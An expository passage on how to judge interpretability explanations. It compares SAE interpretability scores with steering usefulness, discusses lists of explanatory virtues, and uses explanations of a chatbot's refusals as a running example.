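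If explanations with better scores were always more useful, the choice of standard would hardly matter. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this for editing. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and gave each SAE two scores. For interpretability, they measured how well automatic descriptions of the entries predicted which texts would activate them. For usefulness, they steered the model by adding an entry's direction to its activations, and a judge rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on three counts: whether it expressed the concept (C), whether it followed the user's instruction (I) and whether it was fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

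steering score = 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A zero on any count makes the whole score zero, so text that is full of the right concept but unreadable earns nothing.

The two scores agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of about 0.30. If you picked two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one would also be better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest (0.54) for SAEs that used about 50 entries at a time. For those that used 520 or more, it was slightly negative, though not clearly different from zero.

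Wang and colleagues then selected the entries that most changed the model's confidence about the next word. This improved steering by about 52% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected entries, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero and was sometimes negative.

A likely reason is that the interpretability score depends on what activates an entry, while steering depends on what later layers do with it. An entry may respond reliably to recipes but have almost no effect on what the model writes. These results come from small models, one steering benchmark and judgments by language models, and they concern the accuracy of labels rather than explained variance. But they show that a researcher who wants to edit a model can't choose an SAE by its interpretability score alone.

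The evidence on auditing is also mixed. NLAs helped auditors even though many claims in the descriptions were false, and results on some tests of usefulness got worse while explained variance was still rising.

Usefulness has its own problems as a standard. A method can be useful without explaining anything, since a direction that lowers refusals works just as well if nobody knows what it represents. The method also has to be compared with simpler alternatives, such as a plain instruction in the prompt, which may change the model's behavior just as effectively. And usefulness doesn't add up from level to level as explained variance does. Knowing that fiction lowers refusal may be useless to a company until it also knows which stories are dangerous, but the two facts together may be very useful.

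### Several virtues at once

Since each measure can give a bad explanation a good score, some researchers propose using several together. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, review philosophers' work on explanation and find growing agreement that a good explanation combines parsimony with broad scope. They describe explanation as a search for the smallest set of reusable mechanisms that accounts for the largest set of observations. A description-length score already rewards both qualities if the data are broad enough, because a mechanism that works for many behaviors adds to the description length only once.

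In 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi drew up a longer list, a framework of explanatory virtues for interpretability research based on four traditions in the philosophy of science. The virtues include accuracy, simplicity and the power to unify different phenomena. When they compared existing methods against the list, compact proofs did well because they reward several virtues at once. They concluded that the field still needs a clear definition of simplicity, and the trouble with counting bits supports that conclusion.

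The virtues on any such list have no common unit, so a researcher who can choose how much weight to give each one can usually make a favorite explanation come out on top. It is safer to report the measures separately and reject an explanation only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on one. Applied to length and explained variance, this rule rejects "mentions a chemical", which is about as long as "harmful or not" but explains less of the variance in refusal (52.3%). The rule doesn't choose among "harmful or not", the two-level rule, the list of topics and the copy, because each is longer than the one before but predicts better.

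Researchers can distinguish some of these explanations by their scope. A researcher could apply the two-level rule and the list of topics to a second company's chatbot, keeping the distinctions and re-estimating only the mean scores. If the two-level rule still explained most of the variance and the 100 topics added nothing, the differences between topics would probably be quirks of the first chatbot. The copy would do worst in this test because it has no distinctions to carry over.
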